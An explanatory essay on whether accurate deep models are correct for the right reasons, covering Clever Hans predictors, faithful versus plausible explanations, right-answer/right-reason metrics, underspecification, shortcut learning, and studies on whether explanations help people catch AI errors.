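# Can accurate deep models also be reliable? Correct outputs and correct explanations

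## Correct answers, explanations and the ways they can come apart

A deep model is a computer program with many layers of adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples until its outputs match the answers they want. Its accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct. High accuracy does not show why the outputs are correct. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin around 1904 for answering sums and reading questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), reported that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present did. When large blinders hid the questioner, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right count.

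### Models and forms of explanation

The simplest relevant system is a trained classifier. Engineers give it images with labels such as "horse" or "boat", adjust its weights to reduce its errors, and measure its accuracy on images they held back from training.

A vision-language model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training brings the two lists close together when the image and text match. To classify a photograph, a user supplies candidate labels as text and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. This works "zero-shot", with no further training, or after fine-tuning on the user's own labelled images. A language model produces text, and many language models write a step-by-step passage, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

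An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output. One common form is the attribution map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it influenced the output. For an image, these scores form a heatmap. Another form is a list of named concepts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024) used GPT-4 to compile more than 4,000 such concepts for the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photo collection. Those for "American robin" include the breast, beak and tail, each with its typical appearance. Language models can also explain their outputs in written reasoning.

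A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but the viewer has to guess what about them mattered. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023; XAI means explainable AI) gives the example of a program that tells bees from flies. Its heatmap makes little sense to a viewer until a line of text names the flower as the cue. The word "rationale" is narrower than "explanation" and refers to the evidence or reasons behind one particular output. It is also ambiguous, because people use it both for the reasons a model gives and for the reasons it used.

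### Faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process the model actually used. It is plausible if people find it convincing, or if it matches the account they would have given. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for often conflating the two. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they defined plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

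Both of those relations concern the explanation, but a third concerns the model itself. A model has "correct reasons" when the evidence and steps it used really support its answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Camburu warned against mistaking faithfulness for a sound argument about the task, because the sound argument exists independently of how any model decides.

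Photographs of horses make the difference concrete. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep network, the other an older kind of system that summarises local patterns in the image. On "horse" they were almost level, with an average precision of 81.60 for the deep network and 80.45 for the older system. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a system ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not.)

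The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older system's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older system no longer detected a horse, but the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older system's prediction changed to "horse".

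The edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because removing the tag tests whether the model relies on it, as the heatmaps suggest. The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Many of those came from show-jumping events, where the older system relied on the hurdles. The deep network also used irrelevant cues, such as the plain blue strips that preprocessing had added to the edges of aeroplane pictures to make them square.

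The explanation in the tag case was faithful, and it should look unconvincing because the model's reason was bad. Each of the three relations can also fail while the other two hold, as a few hypothetical changes to the horse photograph can illustrate.

Suppose a classifier identifies horses by their saddles. A heatmap highlighting the saddle is faithful, and a viewer who sees the horse's back highlighted will probably accept it. But the classifier is using the wrong feature, and it would label a saddle on a fence as a horse. Now suppose the classifier uses the joint of the hind leg, which does distinguish horses from everything else in the collection. A faithful heatmap highlights only that joint, so a viewer who expected the head is unconvinced, though nothing is wrong with the model or the explanation. Finally, suppose the classifier uses the animal's whole outline, which is a sound basis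 for the label, but a separate program trained to imitate human markings highlights the head. Viewers accept this heatmap even though it doesn't show what the classifier used.

That last arrangement is harmful when the model's reasons are bad. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this setting. Asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot expose the problem, because people who need the explanation can't already tell how the model decided.

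Checking whether users perform better with an explanation does not reveal whether it is unfaithful either. The two researchers invent a counterexample in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. The researchers also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the system's process and so leaves some of it out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

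We can judge whether a reason is correct by comparing it with ground truth, which is a fact about the task, or with expert opinion, which is a belief about that fact and usually a good one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, obtained ground truth by creating 10,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a uniform surface that carries no information. If a question asks, for example, what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, only that sphere can supply the answer.

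Even here, the standard for a correct explanation becomes less clear as the questions become more complex. For the question "How many objects are to the left of the grey cube?", the relevant evidence could be the cube alone or the cube and the objects beside it. Arras and colleagues found no single rule for deciding what counts as evidence, so they prepared three versions of the answer key, from narrow to broad.

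For real photographs or X-rays, researchers mostly have an annotation, such as a box drawn around the horse or a radiologist's outline of a lesion. Annotators can disagree, and they can overlook informative cues. For that reason, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that implausible explanations of right answers can be useful, because they may reveal a bias or something new about the subject. It also distinguishes whether the model's answer is right, which depends on the world, from whether an explanation of that answer is right, which depends on the model's own process. Annotations tend to merge these two questions, though a human's explanation can't answer either. Where no ground truth exists, expert judgement is still the best available substitute for judging a model's reasons, but results that rely on it inherit the experts' mistakes.

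### Four outcomes

An output's answer and its reason can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The abbreviations come from *Beyond Accuracy* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), which shares its title with a different paper by Li, Ma and Peng. The counts below are invented and assume 100 test cases.

| | Right reason | Wrong reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | RR: 36 | RW: 54 | 90 |
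| Wrong answer | WR: 4 | WW: 6 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

RR is the desired outcome. Li and colleagues call it a double-correct prediction and devised a training method to produce more of it. Mao and colleagues had called it "doubly right" in an earlier benchmark. As an example of RW, Li and colleagues show CLIP correctly answering that a street scene contains a red traffic light, while the heatmap marks some red balloons.

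The paper's example of WR fits less well. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images, answers that the door of a truck cab is closed because it lines up with the body and shows no gaps. The door was open, so the stated reason is plausible but almost certainly false. A clearer case of WR would be a classifier that draws its evidence from the bird in the picture but names the wrong species.

Wang and colleagues build two measures from the four counts. Prediction trustworthiness is the share of right answers that have right reasons:

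RR / (RR + RW) = 36 / (36 + 54) = 40%

Inference reliability is the share of right answers among the cases with right reasons:

RR / (RR + WR) = 36 / (36 + 4) = 90%

The hypothetical model is 90% accurate, but six in ten of its correct answers rest on wrong reasons. Its high inference reliability means little until it is compared with the model's accuracy when the reason is wrong. That accuracy is also 90% (54 out of 60), so having the right reason made no difference to how often this model answered correctly.

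Real models don't necessarily behave that way. For one fully fine-tuned version of CLIP on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report 81.19% accuracy, 82.98% prediction trustworthiness and 83.25% inference reliability. These figures imply that the model was right about 72% of the time when its heatmap missed the object, about 11 points less than when the heatmap was on the object.

Every heatmap is computed for the label the annotators gave, even when the model chose another. A WR case therefore means that the model's evidence for the annotators' label lay on the object, not that the model had good grounds for its wrong choice.

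Prediction trustworthiness has a limitation too, because it ignores wrong answers. A model that is right in only 10 cases out of 100, each time for the right reason, scores 100%. *Toward Low-Latency Vision-Language Models with Doubly-Correct Predictions in Egocentric Visual Understanding* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the share of RR among all cases when it applies the scheme to first-person video. In the table, that share is 36%.

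"Inference reliability" is also a narrower idea than reliability. From here on, a reliable model is one that is correct for sound reasons, so it can be expected to stay correct when conditions change. The invented model is not reliable in this sense despite its high test score, because 54 of its 90 correct answers depend on something that could disappear, as the source tag did. Similarly, Hans answered dependably only while he could see someone who knew the answer.

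### Measuring whether a heatmap is in the right place

For image models, the verdict on the reason usually comes from comparing a heatmap with an annotated region. Three measures are common.

- **Intersection over union** first cuts the heatmap at a threshold, so that every pixel is either in or out. It then divides the area that heatmap and region share by the area that the two cover together.
- **Pointing accuracy** uses only the hottest pixel. If it falls inside the region the image counts as a hit, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses.
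- **Heatmap mass** is the sum of the heatmap's values inside the region divided by the sum of its values over the whole image. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy.

In a picture made of 100 equal squares, a bird fills 40. One heatmap highlights 10 squares, all on the bird's head. Another highlights the whole bird and 20 squares of background, all equally brightly. Intersection over union is 10/40, or 25%, for the first heatmap and 40/60, or 67%, for the second. Heatmap mass, the share of the total brightness that falls on the bird, reverses the order, with 100% for the first and 67% for the second.

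Arras and colleagues object to intersection over union because it favours heatmaps that fill the object, whereas a classifier may properly use only part of it. Wang and colleagues show the same problem with an image of a real bird. On intersection over union, a heatmap over the whole body scores 65.5% and one concentrated on the head scores 36.2%. On mass, they score 53.1% and 56.8% respectively.

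Pointing accuracy avoids that problem, but a method can score well on it without using the image's content. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which introduced the measure as the "pointing game", includes a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. This baseline scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC test photographs, where the object is often in the middle, so a method's score of 70% there is almost no evidence that it can locate objects. On the more crowded COCO collection, the baseline scores 27.7%.

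Wang and colleagues count a reason as right when at least half of the heatmap's mass falls inside the region. The result depends a good deal on the region's size. A perfectly even heatmap carries no information, but its mass score equals the region's share of the picture, so it passes whenever the annotator's box fills at least half the image.

The researchers used boxes for ImageNet and a collection of dog photographs, and traced outlines for a bird collection and a set of mixed objects. One version of zero-shot CLIP had a prediction trustworthiness of 87% and 93% on the two sets with boxes, compared with 29% and 63% on the two with outlines. The sets also differ in other ways, so the boxes may explain only part of the gap.

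The 2026 video study changed the rule by combining heatmap mass with coverage, the share of the object that the heatmap covers, and giving coverage far more weight. The stated reason is that a person steering a robot can ignore some heat outside the object but may fail to grasp an object that the display misses. The cut-off is still one half. In the example with 100 squares, the head-only heatmap passes the 2025 rule with a perfect score but fails the 2026 rule with about 0.25. The two studies' percentages of "right reasons" are therefore not comparable.

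All of these measures assume that the heatmap shows what the model used. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* classifies intersection over union and pointing accuracy as measures of plausibility because they compare an explanation with human markings. They can indicate whether the model's reasons are correct only if the heatmap is faithful and the marked region contains the evidence.

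Wang and colleagues put faithfulness outside the scope of their study, citing an earlier test that favoured their heatmap method. When they used a different heatmap method for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, prediction trustworthiness fell from 89.39% to 74.79%, although the model and its answers were the same. Their comparisons between training methods came out the same way with either heatmap method, so the ranking looks more robust than the percentages.

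## Why training for accuracy does not guarantee the right reasons

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. A common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the loss on that example is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. The loss on the whole training set is the average:

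L(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of the n training inputs, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The formula depends on the model's outputs but not on how the model computed them. Two classifiers that give the same outputs on every training photograph have the same loss, even if one relies on the horse and the other on the source tag in the corner.

Many different functions usually come very close to the lowest loss on the training data. Which one training finds depends on the examples and on what the network learns most easily. Test accuracy rarely distinguishes between these functions or shows what they rely on, because engineers usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so a cue that predicts the label in one part also predicts it in the other.

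### A marker that beats the true sign

Suppose engineers train a classifier to detect a lung disease from one hospital's X-rays. A shadow on the lung, which is a true sign of the disease, indicates the right label in 95% of images. A marker that the hospital prints on its X-rays indicates the right label in 98% of them, but in only 50% of images from other hospitals. Half the patients are ill, and the two cues are wrong independently. The numbers are invented, but real X-ray models have learned to use hospital markers.

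| Per 1,000 images | Training hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker both right | 931 | 475 |
| Only the sign right | 19 | 475 |
| Only the marker right | 49 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 25 |
| Correct answers from following the sign | 950 | 950 |
| Correct answers from following the marker | 980 | 500 |

The marker-following model scores highest in a test at the training hospital, and using both cues doesn't improve accuracy. The cues conflict in 68 images, and the marker is right in 49 of them, so the most accurate policy is to follow the marker every time. The sign can still affect the model's confidence, which should be about 72% when the cues conflict and nearly 100% when they agree. That difference lowers the cross-entropy loss, so a well-trained model may well use the sign, but it will give the same answers as a model that follows only the marker.

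More images from the same hospital would not change these proportions, but images from elsewhere would. In an even mixture of the two sources, the marker is right only 74% of the time, while the sign is still right 95% of the time.

Now suppose the marker is right in 95% of the training hospital's images instead of 98%. The cues conflict in 95 images out of 1,000, and each is right in half of them. Whether a model follows the sign, the marker or a random choice between them in those images, its accuracy is 95%.

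### Identical training, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions, as with the tied cues. The paper describes cases like the 98% marker as structural failures, because the best-scoring model has to use the misleading cue and every retrained copy should have the same defect. By contrast, copies from an underspecified procedure that differ only in some arbitrary choice can behave differently once conditions change.

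A model can fit its training data with the wrong parameter values even when it has exactly the right form. In the standard equations for an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.4 and D is 5 and when β is 0.3 and D is 10, so the two pairs fit early case counts equally well. But the equations predict that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. In a simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of D determined which pair the fitting returned.

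Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard deep network for classifying images, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

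On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object that ObjectNet also contains, which is a fairer baseline. Some of the remaining gap reflects lower accuracy, since the copies were right about only 26% of ObjectNet images and two wrong copies can give different wrong answers. But some copies were also better than others on ObjectNet by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002), while their differences on ordinary photographs were consistent with chance (p = 0.203).

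Different behaviour on odd images is only indirect evidence of different reasons. An experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, gives more direct evidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each 20 times to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate.

The researchers then used sentences whose wording settles the answer, but where a model might rely on gender stereotypes about a profession instead. For each profession, they measured how much the output changed with the pronoun's gender, then correlated that change with the actual share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. All the models depended on gender to some extent, but how much they did varied far more than their accuracy.

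The medical results were mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. For ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

Underspecification also has a benefit, because when several cues score equally well, a model can use the true one without scoring lower on the test. D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers can often make models behave more soundly without losing accuracy.

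### The set of equally good models

Statisticians knew long before deep learning became dominant that about equally accurate models can rely on different variables. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression equation, and many of these equations generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Any two of Breiman's three sample equations share at most one variable, whose weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

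He suggested averaging many good models to reduce the ambiguity. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that many different averages may also fit the data well.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea measurable. Their Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class F whose training loss is within a margin θ of the best model's, written f̂:

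R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. If a class contains a million decision trees and 20,000 of them fall within the margin, the ratio is 2%.

Semenova and her co-authors measured the Rashomon ratio on 52 public data sets while allowing the models to become more complex. In all 52, the lowest error fell at first while the ratio grew or stayed about level. Beyond a certain complexity, the error hardly changed and the ratio shrank. They also proved that a large Rashomon set contains simpler models of similar accuracy, provided that simple functions can closely approximate the complex ones in the class.

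A large set of similarly accurate models helps anyone who wants a model with acceptable reasons, because one of them may rely only on features that experts trust. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the existence of many good models, called the Rashomon effect, as mostly "magic". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that where the effect is large, the supposed conflict between accuracy and simplicity disappears.

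Both works mainly concern tables of noisy data, such as health or criminal records, where people with the same recorded details can have different outcomes. In image classification, by contrast, the same photograph always contains the same objects. Rudin notes that the effect may be weaker for such problems and that very complex networks dominate them. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect that a simple formula could replace an image classifier. Many different networks can still reach the same score, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 show.

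### Which cue a network learns

Knowing that many good models exist isn't enough to predict which one training will return. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that training often returns a model that uses a shortcut, a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures doesn't show which rule the network learned. When they put the shapes in other positions, the network's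 accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

They trace the preference for such cues to four things that together determine what is easy to learn:

- **The architecture.** The network in the example connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer, which makes position easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.
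- **The training data.** Most cows in photographs stand on grass, and collecting more photographs does not remove that association.
- **The loss.** Once a simple cue separates the classes, cross-entropy is already low and little error remains to push the network towards other cues.
- **The optimisation method.** The usual procedure, which reduces the loss in many small steps, tends to find simple functions first.

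In the hospital example with tied cues, a sharp marker in a fixed corner would probably be easier to learn than a faint shadow whose shape varies. Most retrained copies might then follow the marker, although both cues fit the data equally well. Agreement among the copies therefore does not prove that their shared rule is the only one that fits the data.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people wanted the model to learn. Nothing in the training pictures makes shape a better basis than position for labeling them "star" or "moon". Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, though people usually have clear expectations about it.

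### Explanations of equally accurate models

An engineer might compute an explanation to find out which cue a model uses. But if equally accurate models work differently, an explanation of one may not hold for the others, and it may be a poor guide to the subject itself. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, illustrates this with 10,000 simulated credit scores from a known formula:

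Score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Each feature's values are spread evenly over a fixed range, independently of the other features: 0 to 50 for credit history, 0 to 10 for inquiries, 0 to 24 for delinquencies and 0 to 1 for utilization. Li trained five kinds of model, all with low error, and explained them with SHAP, which divides each output among the input features. The numbers below are importance scores.

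| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

For the true formula, the importance of inquiries is 15 × 10/4 = 37.5, because the average distance of an evenly spread feature from its mean is a quarter of its range. Inquiries rank first and history second for every model. Only the two least important features change places, in the support vector machine and the convolutional network, and their true importance differs by one point.

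Li attributes the differences to underspecification, but this example demonstrates it weakly. The formula contains no random noise and the features are independent, so ordinary linear regression would recover it exactly. Any model with a very small error on such data must be close to the formula, so the discrepancies must come from the remaining errors in the models or in the SHAP estimates. Equally accurate models can differ much more in their reasons when cues are correlated. In the tied hospital example, two models could both score 95% while one relies only on the sign and the other only on the marker.

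Li's Theorem 1 makes a more general point. It compares a ground-truth model with a model that predicts by following an explanation, and it uses four quantities:

- **e₀** is the most by which the two models' average losses differ on the training distribution.
- **d** is the least average excess loss of the explanation-following model within some region A, a group of cases where the explanation is systematically wrong. Excess loss is this model's loss minus the ground-truth model's.
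- **w** is the weight of a shift. The new distribution takes a share 1 − w of its cases from the original distribution and a share w from region A alone.
- **D** is the excess loss that the shift should expose. It can be at most d − e₀.

On the cases from the original distribution, the average excess loss is no lower than −e₀. On the added cases from region A it is at least d. The average under the new distribution is therefore at least w × d − (1 − w) × e₀, which is no less than w × d − e₀. Setting that last expression equal to D gives the weight:

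w = (D + e₀) / d

With e₀ = 0.01, d = 0.5 and D = 0.09, the weight is 0.10/0.5 = 0.2. As a check, 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.09.

Such a fault can go unnoticed if it affects only a small region. If region A holds 2% of the training cases and the models do equally well everywhere else, an excess loss of 0.5 in A adds only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the average loss. After the shift, A holds 21.6% of the cases and the average excess loss is 0.108, above the guaranteed 0.09.

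The proof uses nothing specific to explanations, so it also applies to the two hospital models. Here each error counts as a loss of 1, and region A is the 2% of images in which the 98% marker is wrong. The sign-following model errs on 5% of those images, so d is 0.95. The models' overall error rates are 2% and 5%, so e₀ is 0.03. At other hospitals the marker is wrong in half the images, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.49. By the theorem, the excess loss there is at least 0.435. In the table of 1,000 images, it is 0.45.

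The theorem shows that a damaging shift exists if the explanation has such a region. It doesn't give the probability of that shift, and moving a fifth of the cases is not a small change. In the plain-language summary, Li also describes the ground-truth model as unchanged by the shift, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. That model's loss can change by up to w times the maximum loss, which is 0.2 in the numerical example if the maximum loss is 1.

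### The case for tested accuracy

One response is that a wrong reason matters only when it leads to wrong answers, and that enough testing will find those. Much of the support for this view comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood after half a century of use. Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make a recurrence of breast cancer less likely, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate model because it is harder to explain puts its patients at risk.

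In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a related position called computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody can explain the process. Durán and Jongsma apply this to medicine, arguing that a doctor with suitable evidence of an algorithm's reliability can be justified in believing its output without being able to follow how the algorithm produced it.

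Durán and Jongsma claim only that belief in the output is justified, and say that this does not by itself justify acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with that gap between belief and action. According to the commentary *Transparent AI* (2021), Durán and Jongsma consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for trust in these models.

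The medical examples support a more demanding test than held-out accuracy. A held-out test shows whether a model's outputs match old records from the same source, and the marker-following model scores 98% on it. A clinical trial shows what happens to patients who receive a treatment. A trial of the model at other hospitals would reveal its failure within a few dozen patients, even without a heatmap.

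A model can also mislead the hospital whose records it was trained on. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals, yet it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk. Accuracy on past cases could not reveal this danger, because it arose only if the model's predictions changed who received treatment.

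Models also differ from drugs in that retraining a network may produce one with the same test score but different behaviour, whereas every packet of aspirin contains the same molecule. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, uses this problem, called underspecification, to argue that a track record alone cannot justify believing that a deep model is reliable. Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, and so varied that a test set can include many of them and still miss others that matter. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in trusting deep models, but not on the basis of past success alone.

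Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that it is unclear how to judge when test evidence is sufficient and diverse enough. They also want explanations that meet two conditions. Each method should give consistent results on relevantly similar cases, and different methods should agree with one another. They concede that several methods can agree and all be wrong. Attribution methods have known failures, so their proposal requires testing the explanation methods as well as the model.

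Testing measures a model's accuracy well when conditions stay the same. If a model is right on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its true accuracy under those conditions is very likely within about 1.4 points of 95%. That may be enough for a fixed model in a stable setting, as long as its results are still checked. Engineers can also test for changes they foresee, such as another hospital or another camera, but the score doesn't guarantee accuracy under changes nobody thought to test. Knowing the model's reasons helps engineers decide what else to test. For example, if they learn that a classifier uses the marker, they can try it on images without one.

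### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Critics of the accuracy-first view also point out that a medical model helps patients only through the doctors who read its output, so a less accurate model that doctors can interpret might do more good. That depends on whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in three experiments with university students.

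The first used RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. Each of 27 participants answered a puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

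In the second experiment, 100 participants in five equal groups each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group worked without AI answers and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw AI answers, 60% of which were correct. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that participants replaced with the right one. The group with written explanations corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), and the group that saw the model's probability for each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). Each of these groups had 20 people, who saw four wrong answers each. The difference across all four groups in the study was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanation and probability groups also saw answers from different AI models, so even a clear difference between them would not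 have isolated the effect of the explanations.

These two percentages have attracted attention because the paper originally made a stronger claim. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in the first version, the researchers claimed there was a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance on AI. The researchers dropped that claim in their August 2026 revision.

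The third experiment had the opposite result. Eighty participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
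| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the group given the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, and it was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on recovery is harder to assess because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and one of them may be a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit problems in words. A reader can compare a claim about an argument with the argument on the page, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The experiments can't confirm this, because the task, the AI model and the quality of the explanations all changed together. If this suggestion is right, the explanations helped because readers could check them against the question, and readers could do that whether or not the explanations described how ChatGPT-5 had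 reached its answer. Even with the explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

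## Experiments in which the right reason is known in advance

Researchers can know in advance which features determine the right answer if they draw artificial scenes, write the rule that produces the labels, or paste a cue into real images and tie it to the label. They can then check which rule a model learned and, separately, whether an explanation method shows that rule.

### A legal condition the networks mostly ignored

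Under Dutch tort law, a person who causes damage must repair it if five conditions hold. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, wrote these conditions using ten yes/no features. That gives 1,024 possible cases, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. One condition is imputability, which requires at least one of three grounds for holding the person responsible: fault, statute or common opinion.

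The researchers trained small neural networks on 500 cases, half with a duty and half without. On new cases drawn the same way, the networks were 98 to 99% accurate. To find out whether the networks had learned imputability, the researchers built a test set in which all the other conditions hold, so that imputability alone decides the answer. Seven of the eight combinations of the three grounds satisfy this condition, so the right answer is "duty" in 112 of the set's 128 cases (87.5%) and "no duty" in the other 16 (12.5%).

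The networks scored about 91 to 94% on this set, but a program that always answers "duty" would score 87.5%. They made no mistakes on the 112 cases with a duty. On the other 16, where the output should be 0, the average output of the deepest networks was 0.875. Steging and colleagues read this as an error rate of 87.5%, or 14 cases out of 16. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because 14 errors would mean an accuracy of 89.1%, while 91 to 94% implies roughly 8 to 12 errors. Either way, the networks were wrong in at least about half of the cases where a ground for the duty was missing.

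The fault was even harder to see on the ordinary test. Half of that test's cases have no duty. They are drawn evenly from the 912 possible cases without a duty, only 16 of which fail on imputability alone. Those 16 make up 0.9% of the test (0.5 × 16/912), so a network could get all of them wrong and still score 99%. They are just as rare in training, where 500 cases would contain about four. Networks trained on all the possible cases scored 99.5% or more on the dedicated set.

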